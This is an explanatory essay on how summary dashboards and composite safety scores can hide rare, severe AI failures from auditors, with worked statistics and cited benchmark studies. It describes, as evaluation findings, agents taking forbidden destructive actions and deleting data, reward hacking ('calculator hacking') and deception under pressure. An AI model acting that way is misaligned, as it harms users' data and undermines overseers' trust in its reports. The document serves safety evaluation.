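# How summary dashboards of model behavior shape auditors' beliefs about safety

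## What a dashboard tells an auditor about a model

In AI evaluation, a dashboard is a page that shows several summaries of a model's behavior so that a reader can judge the model at a glance. A summary is any number, ranking or chart computed from many cases. A case is the record of one run of a model on one task, which a person can read from start to finish. Engineers, customers, journalists and officials use dashboards to compare models. Some of these readers are auditors, people inside or outside the company that built the model who must judge its safety from evidence about its behavior.

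Most test results reach their readers as summaries. For *Evaluation Cards*, a proposed reporting format, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. The usual result consists of a model's name, a benchmark's name and a score. In 96.5% of the model, benchmark and metric combinations, the publisher had left out at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no other party's score to check it against.

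Summaries are useful because reading every transcript in a large dataset is impractical, as Dubois, Zorer and colleagues note in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly notes that aggregate metrics give a quick overview but leave out the context of individual cases, while going through thousands of cases takes a lot of time.

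### Two models on one dashboard

In a hypothetical example, models A and B each run 10,000 tasks with access to a file system. A fails 200 times, always trivially, by saving a file under the wrong name or formatting a date badly. B fails 100 times, and five of those failures permanently destroy data. Those five are severe failures, meaning failures whose harm is very large or cannot be undone.

| | Model A | Model B |
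|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 200 | 100 |
| Failures that destroy data for good | 0 | 5 |
| Pass rate on the dashboard | 98% | 99% |
| Rank on the dashboard | 2 | 1 |

The dashboard shows only the last two rows, both of which are correct. An auditor who wants the model that fails less often should choose B, but one who is about to give the model write access to the only copy of a hospital's records would want to know about the five.

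### From a case to a verdict

The auditor's opinion of B is the result of several steps, each of which loses some information about B's behavior. The model runs a task, software records the run, a grader labels it, the labels become a failure rate, the rates become a composite score, the score becomes a chart or a rank, and the auditor reaches a verdict.

Information is first lost in the choice of tasks. Safety tests rarely produce the harm that worries people, and CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out in a guide for policymakers that many safety metrics are proxies for the actual risk. Evaluators of biological risk, for example, measure whether a model provides relevant information or shortens the time a person needs to plan an attack. The results also omit anything the task writers did not think to test. If A and B worked only on disposable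 files, the 10,000 tasks might have given them few chances to destroy anything that mattered.

The record of a run, called a log, may include the instructions, the model's replies and reasoning, each call to an outside tool and its result, time stamps and error codes, according to Dubois and colleagues. Less information has to be lost in the log than at any other stage, though the log is not always complete. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that it can be difficult to work out exactly what input the model received, because its instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the software wrapped around the model and partly from the model's provider.

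Then a grader turns the log into a label, usually pass or fail. The grader may be a program that compares an answer with a key, a set of software tests, or a second language model acting as judge. This step probably loses the most information about rare severe failures. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting a Git branch, a separate line of work in a shared code repository. Both receive the same label. In the example, B's five destroyed datasets get the same "fail" as A's misnamed files. A "pass" can also hide harm, because an agent may break a security policy on its way to a correct final answer. If the grader looked only at final answers, B's true count of severe failures could be higher than five.

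Labels can also be wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) reports a case in which every AI judge on a panel chose the same one of two answers, but that choice contradicted the reference label. Sometimes the task is at fault. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a test in which a model plays a customer service agent. When they removed those tasks, the share that a model solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. The published scores had understated the models' capabilities, so a mistake at this step doesn't always make a model look better than it is.

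Counting the labels gives the failure rate, which is the share of cases in which the model did something the test counts as wrong. The rate is 2% for A and 1% for B. It doesn't show which cases failed, so B's hundred failures would give the same 1% whether they all came from one type of task or were spread across the test.

A composite score merges the results for several properties into one number. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a public dashboard with such a score, the Risk Index. The center runs six tests, which cover help with dual-use biology, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), overconfidence, lying under pressure, strategic deception, and harmful acts in text adventure games. It averages the six results on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. A reader who sees only the index cannot tell which tests a model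 did badly on.

A ranking also omits how far apart the models' scores are. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, new at the time, had the lowest average, 33.6, and the newsletter's writers called it the safest frontier model. It would have held the same place with an average of 3 or 60 if every other model had scored higher. A reader who stopped at the leaderboard would also have missed what the Center for AI Safety reported further down in the same issue, that Anthropic's own audit had found the model somewhat vulnerable to certain jailbreaks and had noted a tendency toward dishonesty.

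Finally, a person decides what the numbers mean. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines this step using documents that AI companies have published. Under OpenAI's safety framework, staff compile test results into a report for the company's Safety Advisory Group, along with observations that affect how to read them. Deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold then requires judgment about all the evidence, and the outcome is a category. The public scorecard for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, rated persuasion "Medium". That rating was based on two findings, that the model's text had marginally crossed from low to medium risk and that its voice had stayed in the low range.

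Auditors get little guidance on interpreting results. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, explicitly leaves interpretation out of its best-practice document. CSET treats interpretation as a separate stage and warns that a good test result does not guarantee good performance in real use.

### Four beliefs that a single score can blur

An auditor who reads "98% against 99%" may form an opinion on how often each model fails, how bad the failures are, how sure anyone can be, and whether to release the model. The score is much more informative about some of these questions than others.

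The dashboard is informative about how often each model fails. If the runs are independent, the one-percentage-point gap between A and B is almost six times its standard error, the usual measure of how much a figure varies by chance. B almost certainly fails less often than A on tasks like these.

A dashboard's pass rate does not show how severe the failures are. A model that passes 98% of 10,000 tests has 200 failures, which could be misnamed files or destroyed databases. Professional auditors disagree on how to weigh severity against frequency. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) gave four practitioners a dashboard of audit findings about an AI shopping assistant and watched them use it. One went straight to the category with the most failures, another put severity before frequency, and a third would have escalated failures of privacy, fairness or policy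 however rare they were. Four participants are too few to show how common each approach is, but the study does show that professionals can set different priorities from the same dashboard.

Statisticians can estimate how much a score might vary by chance, and NIST, the US standards agency, has published methods for doing so more precisely, illustrated with 22 language models on three benchmarks. These methods help an auditor judge how often a behavior occurs, but they help less with rare events because there are so few to count. Suppose models A and B were equally prone to destroying data, and five such failures occurred between them. All five would still come from the same model about one time in sixteen. An auditor who sees all five come from B therefore knows that B can destroy data, but has only moderate evidence that A is less likely to. Error bars also don't account for doubt about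 whether the tasks resemble real use.

A person can also think a risk is low and still be unsure. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at the independent evaluator METR, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report. They examined misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. A dashboard cell reading "low" would have omitted their judgment that the evidence was inadequate.

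Whether to release a model depends on facts outside the test: what the model will have access to, which safeguards surround it, and what people would use instead. B may be the better choice for a company that backs up its files every hour, but a reckless one for a company that does not. Agreeing on the level of risk does not always settle what to do next. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

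### The case against dashboards, and how to test it

Critics of dashboards worry that a good summary makes auditors more confident in a model's safety than the underlying cases justify. Their argument has four premises, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

1. *Summaries drop the information about rare severe failures.* This is a question for statistics. For any given summary, one can work out whether models with very different worst cases would produce the same number.
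2. *Readers do not make up for the loss.* An auditor who sees 99% is free to ask about the other 1%. Experiments on how people read charts, and on how a stated accuracy figure changes their trust, bear on whether they do.
3. *Having a summary makes auditors check less.* The evidence comes from studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output in place of one's own search, and from research on professional auditors.
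4. *Inspecting cases would reveal what the summary left out.* Studies of how well people find rare targets bear on this, as do trials of software that searches transcripts.

If summaries lose the information and auditors fail to compensate, auditors will hold mistaken beliefs, whatever their checking habits. Reduced checking would explain why those beliefs persist even when the logs are easy to open. The remedy, reading individual transcripts, depends entirely on the claim that reading them finds severe failures. If it is a poor way to find five bad runs among 10,000, an auditor who replaced the dashboard with transcripts would still miss the severe failures and would also lose the failure rate.

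There is some evidence that readers question what a dashboard shows them. The four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed asked what the audits had covered, whether an attack would work again after a fix, and how far they could trust the AI tools that helped produce the findings. But they were specialists, and the interviewers had asked them to think aloud about what was missing, which is not how most people read a leaderboard.

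To test the whole argument, researchers could take models with known severe failures, randomly assign safety auditors to see either a dashboard or the cases, give both groups the same amount of time, and compare their verdicts. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so the evidence has to come from similar tasks.

The closest evidence comes from the other half of the study by Park and colleagues. In it, 71 university students, most of whom had never attacked an AI system, looked for failures in the shopping assistant for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. With help, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the students rated 43% of the exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% without help. Because the students judged success and severity themselves, the study cannot show whether they provoked worse behavior with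 help or judged the same behavior differently. The study varied the help students received, and they could read the exchanges in full in both conditions.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) addresses format more directly, comparing a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI use with a full report. The researchers collected 235 responses from developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Developers gave the card 67 points for usability and the report 59, though some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. A high usability score also does not mean that a reader has understood the risk.

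## How averages hide rare and severe failures

We can test most of the first premise, that summaries drop the information about rare severe failures, with arithmetic alone. A pass rate is an average that counts every pass as 1 and every failure as 0, so model B would score 99% whether all or none of its hundred failures destroyed data.

More testing does not help with this. A million runs would give very precise failure rates for A and B, but an auditor who saw only those rates would still not know which model had the more severe failures.

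### What a clean test can rule out

Even a grader that records severity perfectly can only record failures that occur during the test. A model that destroys data once in every 50,000 runs has an 82% chance of completing a 10,000-run test without destroying any. The auditor then sees zero such failures and has to decide how much reassurance to take from that.

Suppose a severe failure has the same probability p on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean test is very unlikely, so seeing one is evidence against large values of p. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives is the solution of

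(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

If a model completes 10,000 test runs without a severe failure, its true severe failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model handling a million similar tasks a day would fail severely about 300 times a day.

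| Clean runs in the test | Highest rate not ruled out | Severe failures per day at a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. They depend on the grader catching every severe failure. If it misses half of them, the upper bound after 10,000 clean runs doubles to 600 severe failures a day.

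Model A destroyed no data in 10,000 runs, so by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. Model B's five cases of data destruction give an estimate of 5 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 11.7 in 10,000, which overlaps A's range.

### From one try to many

The same multiplication gives the chance of at least one failure in k tries. The chance of no failure is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one is

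1 − (1 − p)^k

If B destroys data on 5 runs in 10,000, a user who gives it 100 tasks has a 5% chance of losing data. The chance rises to 39% over 1,000 tasks and to more than 99% over 10,000, while B's pass rate stays at 99%.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to a model that gets a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model gives one harmful answer a day on average. Their footnote treats the chance of at least one harmful answer a day as 1 too, but that approximation works only when the number of queries times the chance per query is well below 1. The actual chance is 63%, since some days have two or three harmful answers and 37% of days have none.

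Testing a model only once per request can miss harmful responses. Researchers put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open-weight models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and then drew 10,000 answers per request at random. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when tested once, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 answers. Olmo-3-7B went from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of the models also changed with the number of tries. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama at 1.6% on single answers, but reached only 63.9% over 10,000. Few users would ask the same question 10,000 times, but a popular service may well get similar questions from that many people.

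Failures often share a cause, but both formulas assume they are independent, meaning that a failure on one run makes a failure on another no more likely. Suppose B destroys data only when folder names contain a certain character, one company in a hundred has such folders, and B destroys data on one in 20 of that company's tasks. B's average rate across all companies is still 5 in 10,000, so the formula would give every company a 39% chance of losing data within 1,000 tasks. But 99 companies out of 100 would lose nothing, and the other would lose data about 50 times. When failures cluster, the formula overstates the chance that a given user sees any failure and understates the damage to those who do.

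A test with no severe failures is also weaker evidence of safety when its runs are clustered. If the 10,000 runs are 100 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the task alone determines whether the model fails, the auditor has 100 independent observations. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%, or 30,000 severe failures a day. If a dashboard reports "10,000 runs" without the number of distinct tasks, the reader can't tell which bound applies.

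### Weighting failures by severity

A pass rate counts every failure equally, so an obvious fix is to give severe failures more weight. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They start with a list of constraints, such as not exposing personal data and not carrying out destructive operations. A language model judge then checks each run for violations, and they calculate three figures from its findings.

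- **Compliance** is the share of tasks with no violation.
- **Harm** covers only the tasks with a violation. Each gets the weight of its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The score is 1 minus the average weight, so higher is better.
- **The combined safety score** is 1 minus the probability of a violation times the expected severity of a violation. The formula comes from classical risk analysis.

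We can apply this to A and B by counting every failure as a violation, with a severity of 0.25 for a misnamed file and 1 for destroyed data. A's compliance is 0.98 and all its violations have severity 0.25, so its combined score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.995. B's compliance is 0.99 and its average severity is (95 × 0.25 + 5 × 1) / 100 = 0.2875, so its combined score is 1 − 0.01 × 0.2875, or about 0.997.

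B still scores better than A when severity is included, because of the weights. If a trivial failure counts as 1 unit of harm and a severe one as s units, A's total is 200 and B's is 95 + 5s. B therefore scores worse only if destroying data is more than 21 times as bad as misnaming a file. Rabanser and colleagues' weights make it four times as bad. At that ratio, B could destroy data in 33 of its 100 failures and still score better than A. A ratio of four is plainly too low for a hospital's only copy of its records, and an auditor who sees only 0.995 and 0.997 cannot tell that the result depends on that ratio.

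The harm score alone ranks A above B, 0.75 to 0.7125. But because the score is an average over violations, a model can raise it by committing more trivial ones. If B misnamed another 1,000 files and destroyed the same amount of data as before, its harm score would rise to about 0.747. Its compliance would fall to 0.89, so a reader who had both figures would notice that something was wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint and leave it out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. They argue that safety violations are a tail phenomenon, and that averaging would hide the danger of a model that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Their safety score is itself an average, so the same objection applies to it. Their hypothetical model would score 0.99, and so would a model that commits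 low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and nothing worse.

In tests of 15 models on τ-bench, the customer service test, high-severity violations were rare and the newest models broke the fewest rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. However, the sample was small. Each model attempted 26 tasks five times each, for a total of 130 runs before any changes to the wording or tools. A model with no severe violation in 130 independent runs could still have a true rate of 2.3%, and repeats of the same task are unlikely to be fully independent.

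### Severe errors in two benchmarks

How much a mean misleads depends on whether frequent failures and severe failures go together. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) collected data on this from radiology. Their benchmark, RadSaFE-200, has 200 multiple-choice questions, and a radiologist marked each answer option that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. A wrong answer with this mark is a high-risk error. The researchers tested 34 models under six conditions, which differed in the reference material given with each question. The last column below shows high-risk errors as a share of all wrong answers.

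| Material given with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Share of wrong answers that were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
| The same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
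| As much retrieved text as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |

Accuracy was a fairly good guide to large differences in high-risk error. The clinician's explanation improved both accuracy and high-risk error in all 34 models. But the clinician who wrote it knew the correct answer, so the improvement is closer to an upper limit than to what a realistic setup would achieve. The share of wrong answers that were high-risk also varied little.

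Accuracy was a worse guide to safety when two conditions had similar accuracy. Replacing the single search with a multi-step search raised accuracy by 2.1 points but also raised high-risk errors by 0.7 points, a difference of only one or two questions per model. Dangerous overconfidence, the paper's term for high-risk errors that a model repeats consistently when asked again, rose more, from 5.7% to 8.0%. An auditor who chose between the two systems on accuracy would have picked the one with more high-risk errors. Wind and colleagues conclude that accuracy and safety diverge, but their figures support a narrower claim, that small gains in accuracy are poor evidence of small gains in safety.

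The averages also hide where the errors are. When the 34 models answered without reference material, more than half of them made a high-risk error on each of 15 questions, and 33 made one on the worst question. If the errors had been spread evenly, about four models would have made one on each question. Those 15 questions make up 7.5% of the benchmark but account for about 46% of the high-risk errors. A hospital's risk would be much higher than the 12% average if its patients resembled those 15 cases, and lower if it rarely saw such patients.

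Because the models tend to fail on the same questions, one model is a poor check on another. Wind and colleagues had groups of three models vote on the answers. Without reference material, all three picked the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. If three models each erred independently at the average rate of 26.5%, all three would be wrong on fewer than 2% of questions, and they would agree on a wrong option even less often.

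The definition of a severe error also matters. The radiologist also used a stricter label for options that directly support an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. No model chose such an option on any of the 15 worst questions, so a count of unsafe answers would have missed all 15, even though most of the models made a high-risk error on each one.

Destructive actions by AI agents are closer to the example of models A and B. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models that worked with outside tools such as databases and file stores. Some tasks came with a list of forbidden actions, such as a destructive write. Agents had access to a tool for a forbidden action in 8,496 runs and used it in 75 of them (0.9%). The researchers found this reassuring because even the weakest models seldom took the forbidden action. The agents worked with recordings of earlier sessions,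 so the test destroyed no real data.

The figures "0.9%" and "75 destructive calls" can give readers different impressions of the same result. At that rate, a million similar runs a day would produce about 8,800 destructive calls. A user with 100 such tasks would have a 59% chance of at least one, if the runs were independent. The percentage also depends on which runs are counted. The 0.9% covers only runs where a destructive tool was available, while the rate across all 54,000 runs in the study is 0.14%. A dashboard could accurately show either percentage, but 0.14% understates how often destructive calls occur when a destructive tool is available.

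Auditors can also learn little about any one model from the pooled figure. Dividing 8,496 runs among 24 models gives 354 each. If a model made no destructive call in 354 runs, the upper bound on its rate would still be about 0.85%, nearly the same as the group average. Its clean record would therefore be weak evidence that it is more careful than an average model.

DynamicMCPBench also shows that repeated attempts at a task can be far from independent. It counts a task as solved only if all three attempts succeed. The best model succeeded on 58.9% of single attempts. If the attempts had been independent at that rate, it would have solved about 20% of tasks, but it solved 51.2%. The model mostly passed or failed the same tasks each time, so running one task three times reveals much less than running three different tasks. The ranking does not separate kinds of failure, because Kamiński and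 colleagues fail a run that includes a forbidden action just as they fail one that stops before the task is done.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Ruling out very rare failures takes millions of runs, so researchers have tried to estimate their rate from fewer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a query can be risky even if the model answered it safely once. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A pass or fail label on a single answer gives very little information about that probability. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or sometimes by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

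The method measures this probability for 100 to 1,000 queries, uses only the ten highest values, and rescales them with the formula −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the rescaled values of the riskiest queries fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger set. For example, the riskiest 1% and 0.1% of queries in a test of 1,000 help predict the riskiest query among 100,000. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all queries, which is a version of the k-tries formula that gives each query its own probability.

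The main tests covered requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value for the riskiest query, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error stayed below 0.02.

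The comparison with a simpler method bears on the first premise. That method fitted a standard curve to all the queries, so it extrapolated from the model's typical behavior. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten riskiest queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here because they make a model look safer than it is. The better method uses only ten values, though, so a different sample of queries can shift its forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test.

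Measuring the probability that a query produces a harmful answer can take thousands of samples. Angell and colleagues reduce that number by altering the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sampling from it. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack, and a language model still has to judge which answers are harmful.

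An estimate of how likely a model is to answer a prompt harmfully is accurate only for that prompt's exact wording, and can be badly wrong for the same request worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was just under one in a million, but for the riskiest rephrasing it was 19%.

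Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often a new model would show different kinds of misbehavior after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecast for each kind of misbehavior was the share of these replies that contained it. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and for GPT-5.4 the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

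Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing what its developers wanted. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more useful when a rate changed by at least half, and in those cases they got the direction right 84% of the time.

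The researchers estimated that they could detect a new kind of misbehavior at rates down to about 0.003%, or 30 cases in a million conversations. That covers common faults well, but 30 catastrophic cases a day would be far too many. Williams and colleagues therefore say that traditional stress tests remain crucial for tail risks.

### Whether a different statistic solves the problem

A defender of dashboards could reply that the mean is at fault and that a better statistic would fix the problem. Researchers already use several tail measures, which describe the worst outcomes instead of the typical one. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports three figures alongside the mean: the lowest score in any run, the average of the worst 20% of runs, and the share of runs that score at least 0.9. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) uses a measure called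 Worst@k. The researchers had a model answer each of 60 medical cases ten times. For each case, they drew k of the ten scores at random and kept the lowest, then averaged these lowest scores over the 60 cases.

All of these measures are summaries, so if they work, the first premise is too broad. We can test this on models A and B by scoring each run as 1 minus the severity weight from earlier. A pass scores 1, a trivial failure 0.75 and destroyed data 0.

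| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 98% | 99% | B |
| Combined safety score | 0.995 | 0.997 | B |
| Average of the worst 20% of runs | 0.975 | 0.986 | B |
| Average of the worst 0.1% of runs | 0.75 | 0.375 | A |
| Worst single run | 0.75 | 0 | A |

The worst 20% is 2,000 runs, which includes every failure of both models along with many passes, so it ranks the models exactly as the overall average does. A ranks higher only when the measure covers the worst 115 runs or fewer, a little over 1% of the test. A tail measure can reveal that B destroyed data only if its designer chose a small enough tail.

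Comparing models by their worst run or their ten worst runs also requires the grader to have recorded severity. If the grader recorded only pass or fail, the ten worst runs of each model are all fails, so neither measure shows a difference between A and B.

Worst@k can hide a severe failure in another way, because its last step averages the lowest score from each case. If the lowest score is 0.9 in 59 cases and 0 in the sixtieth, the result is 0.885, the same as for a model whose lowest score is 0.885 in every case.

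Reporting the score from a model's worst single run avoids this averaging, but one grading mistake can determine that score. The score is also the same for a model that destroyed data once and a model that did so 500 times. It can only get worse as testing continues, so a developer who tests more will tend to report a lower figure.

Summaries can preserve information about rare and severe failures. The line "Runs that destroyed data: A 0, B 5" is enough to show an auditor the difference between the two models. Pass rates lose this information, and so do severity-weighted averages whose weights are too close together. But a count covers only a kind of harm that someone thought to count, and a count of zero does not show that the true rate is zero. By the rule of three, zero failures in n independent runs is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 3/n.

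## How composite scores and rankings change the comparison between models

A model that refuses harmful requests may still get facts wrong or take unauthorized actions. Dashboards often combine scores for several such behaviors into one composite score, and the method they use can change which model looks safer, even when every underlying score is correct.

### How a good score offsets a bad one

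Suppose an auditor is choosing between models C and D, and each score is the percentage of tests passed.

| | Model C | Model D | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 91 | 97 | D |
| Accuracy | 91 | 97 | D |
| Avoiding unauthorized actions | 99 | 90 | C |
| Mean of the three | 93.7 | 94.7 | D |
| Lowest of the three | 91 | 90 | C |
| Floor of 95 on avoiding unauthorized actions | Pass | Fail | C |

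D takes unauthorized actions ten times as often as C but still has the higher mean, because a good score on one property can offset a bad one on another. This is called compensation. In an equal-weight mean, a point gained on accuracy makes up for a point lost on avoiding unauthorized actions.

Which model ranks first depends on the weights. If avoiding unauthorized actions has weight w and the other two properties share the rest equally, C scores 91 + 8w and D scores 97 − 7w, so C ranks first when w exceeds 0.4. Raising the weight from a third to a half would turn D's one-point lead into a 1.5-point lead for C. Switching to the geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, doesn't change the ranking, as D still leads by 94.6 to 93.6.

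Ranking models by their lowest score stops high scores from making up for a low one, but it ignores the other scores. D's rank would not change if both its 97s rose to 100, and a model that scored 90 on all three properties would tie with it. A floor is more selective because it applies only to the property the auditor cares about most. Someone still has to choose the level, and both models would pass a floor of 90.

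Compensation also occurs in published results. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MTVA-Bench*, tested seven language models as the decision-making part of a telephone service agent. Another model played the caller in 490 scenarios. Half of the overall score was for the task, which covered using the right tools with the right details and following the rules. The other half was for the conversation, including whether the model remembered what the caller had said and wrote replies that a speech system could read aloud. These are the results for four of the models:

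| Model | Tool-call checks | Task | Conversation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.2 | 73.6 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.6 | 62.4 | 54.2 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.5 | 62.9 | 44.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.2 | 62.8 | 36.3 | 49.5 |

Luna, GPT-5.2 and Qwen scored within half a point of each other on the task but 18 points apart on conversation. GPT-5.2 said nothing to the caller during 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls. Qwen wrote 43 of its 60 Hindi conversations mostly in Latin letters, which a Hindi speech system cannot pronounce properly. An auditor who saw only the task score would have thought the three models were about equally good.

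The overall score separates the models, but it hides a weakness in the top one. GPT-5.6 Sol came first overall but fifth of seven on the tool-call checks, the part of the task score that a program can verify exactly. Its results from the two AI judges made up for that low rank.

The judge flagged between 162 and 1,051 rule violations per model that did not count toward any score because no scoring criterion covered them. Mishra and colleagues read 12 of these and found that all 12 were real, including one in which a model disclosed information before checking the caller's identity.

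### When averaging is justified

An auditor who has to pick one model must weigh the models' properties against each other. Without a composite score, the auditor makes that trade-off privately, while a composite with published weights at least lets other people see the weights and object to them.

Averaging also reduces noise. Suppose C and D were each given 1,000 independent tests per property. The one-point gap between their lowest scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it could easily be chance. The one-point gap between their means has a standard error of only 0.6 points. In the voice-agent study, the 95% interval for the difference in overall score excluded zero for every pair of neighboring models.

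But a precise average is useful only if it measures something the auditor wants to know. C leads D by nine points on avoiding unauthorized actions, which is about nine times the standard error of that difference, yet D has a slightly higher mean score.

One way to decide which scores belong together is item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. Instead of counting correct answers, it estimates an ability for each test-taker and two properties for each question, or item. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. The probability that a model passes an item is

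P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 62% when a is 0.5 and 88% when a is 2.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked at which abilities rose and fell together across the 134 models with complete results. A single factor, which could be called "safety", explained 47% of the variation. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

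HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two had a correlation of 0.89. Averaging them is reasonable because they measure nearly the same thing. Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01, so their average only reflects someone's decision about how much each should count and doesn't measure either more precisely.

Some benchmarks reward opposite behavior. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, and ability on it correlated at about −0.7 with ability on the refusal tests HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. If a suite has several refusal tests and only one test of excessive refusal, a model that refuses more of everything gets a higher average. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

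### Short tests can keep the score and lose the failures

Item response theory can also make tests much shorter. An item's information about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the model has an even chance of passing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had a program choose the most informative item, record the response, update the ability estimate and repeat. With about ten items, the program estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than it did with ten random items. This used 97–99% fewer items than the full benchmarks.

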